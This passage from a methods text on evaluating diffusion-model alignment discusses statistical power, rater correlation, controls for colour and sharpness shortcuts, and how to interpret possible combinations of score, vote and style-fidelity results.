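This limit affects published studies. The blind study in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) collected 1,500 judgements but used only 100 prompts. The human evaluation in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) collected 300 responses on 100 prompts, 25 for each of four styles. Even if all 300 responses were independent and concerned one pair of generators, the study would have had about a 41% chance of detecting a true 55% win rate. For a single style, with 75 responses, the chance would have been about 14%. Such studies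 can detect large improvements but can easily miss a moderate loss in one style.

Votes from the same rater are also correlated, because someone who likes the trained generator's usual look will tend to choose it again. Suppose this correlation is only 0.02 and each prompt gets five votes. Showing that a 55% preference extends to people outside the study would take a total of about 2,000 votes with 100 raters, but about 7,900 with 20. With 15 raters or fewer, no number of votes would be enough. These correlations are illustrative, so researchers should estimate them in a trial and account for both prompts and raters in the final analysis.

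Testing several questions requires still more comparisons. If researchers test four questions and want to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, a simple correction raises the number of independent comparisons needed for each question from 783 to about 1,110. Only prompts that request a style count towards the style question, so a study with 1,200 prompts, of which 200 name a style, may be large enough for overall preference but too small to detect a modest change in style.

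### Controls for shortcuts

A trained generator may win a vote against the original mainly because its pictures are brighter, more colourful or sharper. The simplest control is to edit the original generator's images until their average saturation, brightness and sharpness match the trained generator's, and run the vote again. If the trained generator's win rate drops from 60% to 52%, a basic photo filter could have provided most of the improvement. The vote on unedited images is still needed to show which generator's ordinary output people prefer.

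Researchers can also adjust for these differences statistically. They could fit

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b₁ × (difference in saturation) + b₂ × (difference in brightness) + …

where P is the probability that a person chooses the trained generator's image. The constant a estimates its advantage when both images have the same saturation, brightness and so on. A 60% win rate corresponds to 0.41 on the left side. If the trained images are more saturated by 0.5 units on average and b₁ is 0.6, saturation accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

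Ban and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their preference model's training images by at most 5%, so a generator could still raise its score by making larger changes. The final comparison therefore needs its own controls for these properties.

Resolution is easier to control, because both generators can produce images of the same size. The test should use the image size and number of sampling steps that users will get. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on 512 × 512 images made in 10 steps but tested it at 1024 × 1024 with 50 steps. An improvement that remains after this change is more useful than one that appears only under training conditions.

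Facial attractiveness needs a separate check, because people tend to rank attractive faces higher even when asked about fidelity. Researchers could report results separately for prompts without people and, for the remaining prompts, compare images whose faces were independently rated as similarly attractive. If a generator's advantage appears only in portraits with more attractive faces, calling it a general improvement in style would be misleading.

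#### When a control removes a real improvement

Saturation can be part of the requested style. Suppose a user asks for a brightly coloured pop-art poster, and the original generator makes a dull one. If training teaches the generator to use the right colours, adjusting for saturation will remove some of the real improvement. Matching images on sharpness or brightness could likewise hide real improvements in a woodcut or a night scene, respectively.

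Comparing several styles can help distinguish improvement from a shortcut. A generator that has learned the styles should make pop art more saturated and ink wash less so, while one that relies on a shortcut will increase saturation in both. Researchers should measure how colour changes for each kind of prompt and ask experts whether the change suits the style. For prompts that specify a palette or finish, the experts' answer should count for more than the adjusted win rate.

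Likewise, a glamorous film poster may call for an attractive face, but an ordinary passport photograph does not. Adjusting for attractiveness in every image would treat a more attractive face as equally suspicious in both.

The test should also include prompts for plain, rough or ugly pictures, such as a flat diagram, a badly lit snapshot or a deliberately clumsy drawing. Guo and colleagues used a language model to write such prompts, but in a test of training, people who want these pictures should write the prompts and choose between the original and trained generators. Raters who see only the images may mistake deliberate roughness for a defect.

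These prompts are a strong check because the usual shortcuts work against the request. A generator that makes every picture brighter and smoother may win on ordinary prompts, but it should lose on these if people value getting what they asked for. If they still choose the polished pictures, researchers should report that preference separately from the style ratings, because polish doesn't make the pictures match the request better.

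### What the possible results would show

A "flat" vote means little in a small study. A 50% win rate in 100 independent comparisons is compatible with a true win rate between about 40% and 60%. Narrowing that range to between 47% and 53% takes about 1,070 independent comparisons. Similarly, finding no loss of requested style is evidence that the style survived only if the test could have detected a loss.

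| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Score up, votes up, requested styles more faithful | Style has improved in both senses, if the result also holds on new prompts and with the controls |
| Score up, votes up, requested style not tested | People prefer the pictures overall, but the generator may follow named styles better or worse than before |
| Score up, votes flat | The higher score brought no noticeable overall benefit, if the study was large enough to find one |
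| Score up, votes rise and then fall | Training helped at first but went on too long, so an earlier copy is better |
| Votes up, style fidelity down | The usual look is more popular, but users have less control over style |
| Votes up, but flat once colour and sharpness match | A simple filter could give much of the benefit, unless the prompts called for those colours or that sharpness |
| Votes up, variety down | Single pictures are more popular, but users get a narrower choice |
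| Votes flat, style fidelity up | The generator follows requested styles better, although this doesn't change which pictures people choose overall |
| Score flat, votes up | The pictures have improved in ways that the score does not measure |
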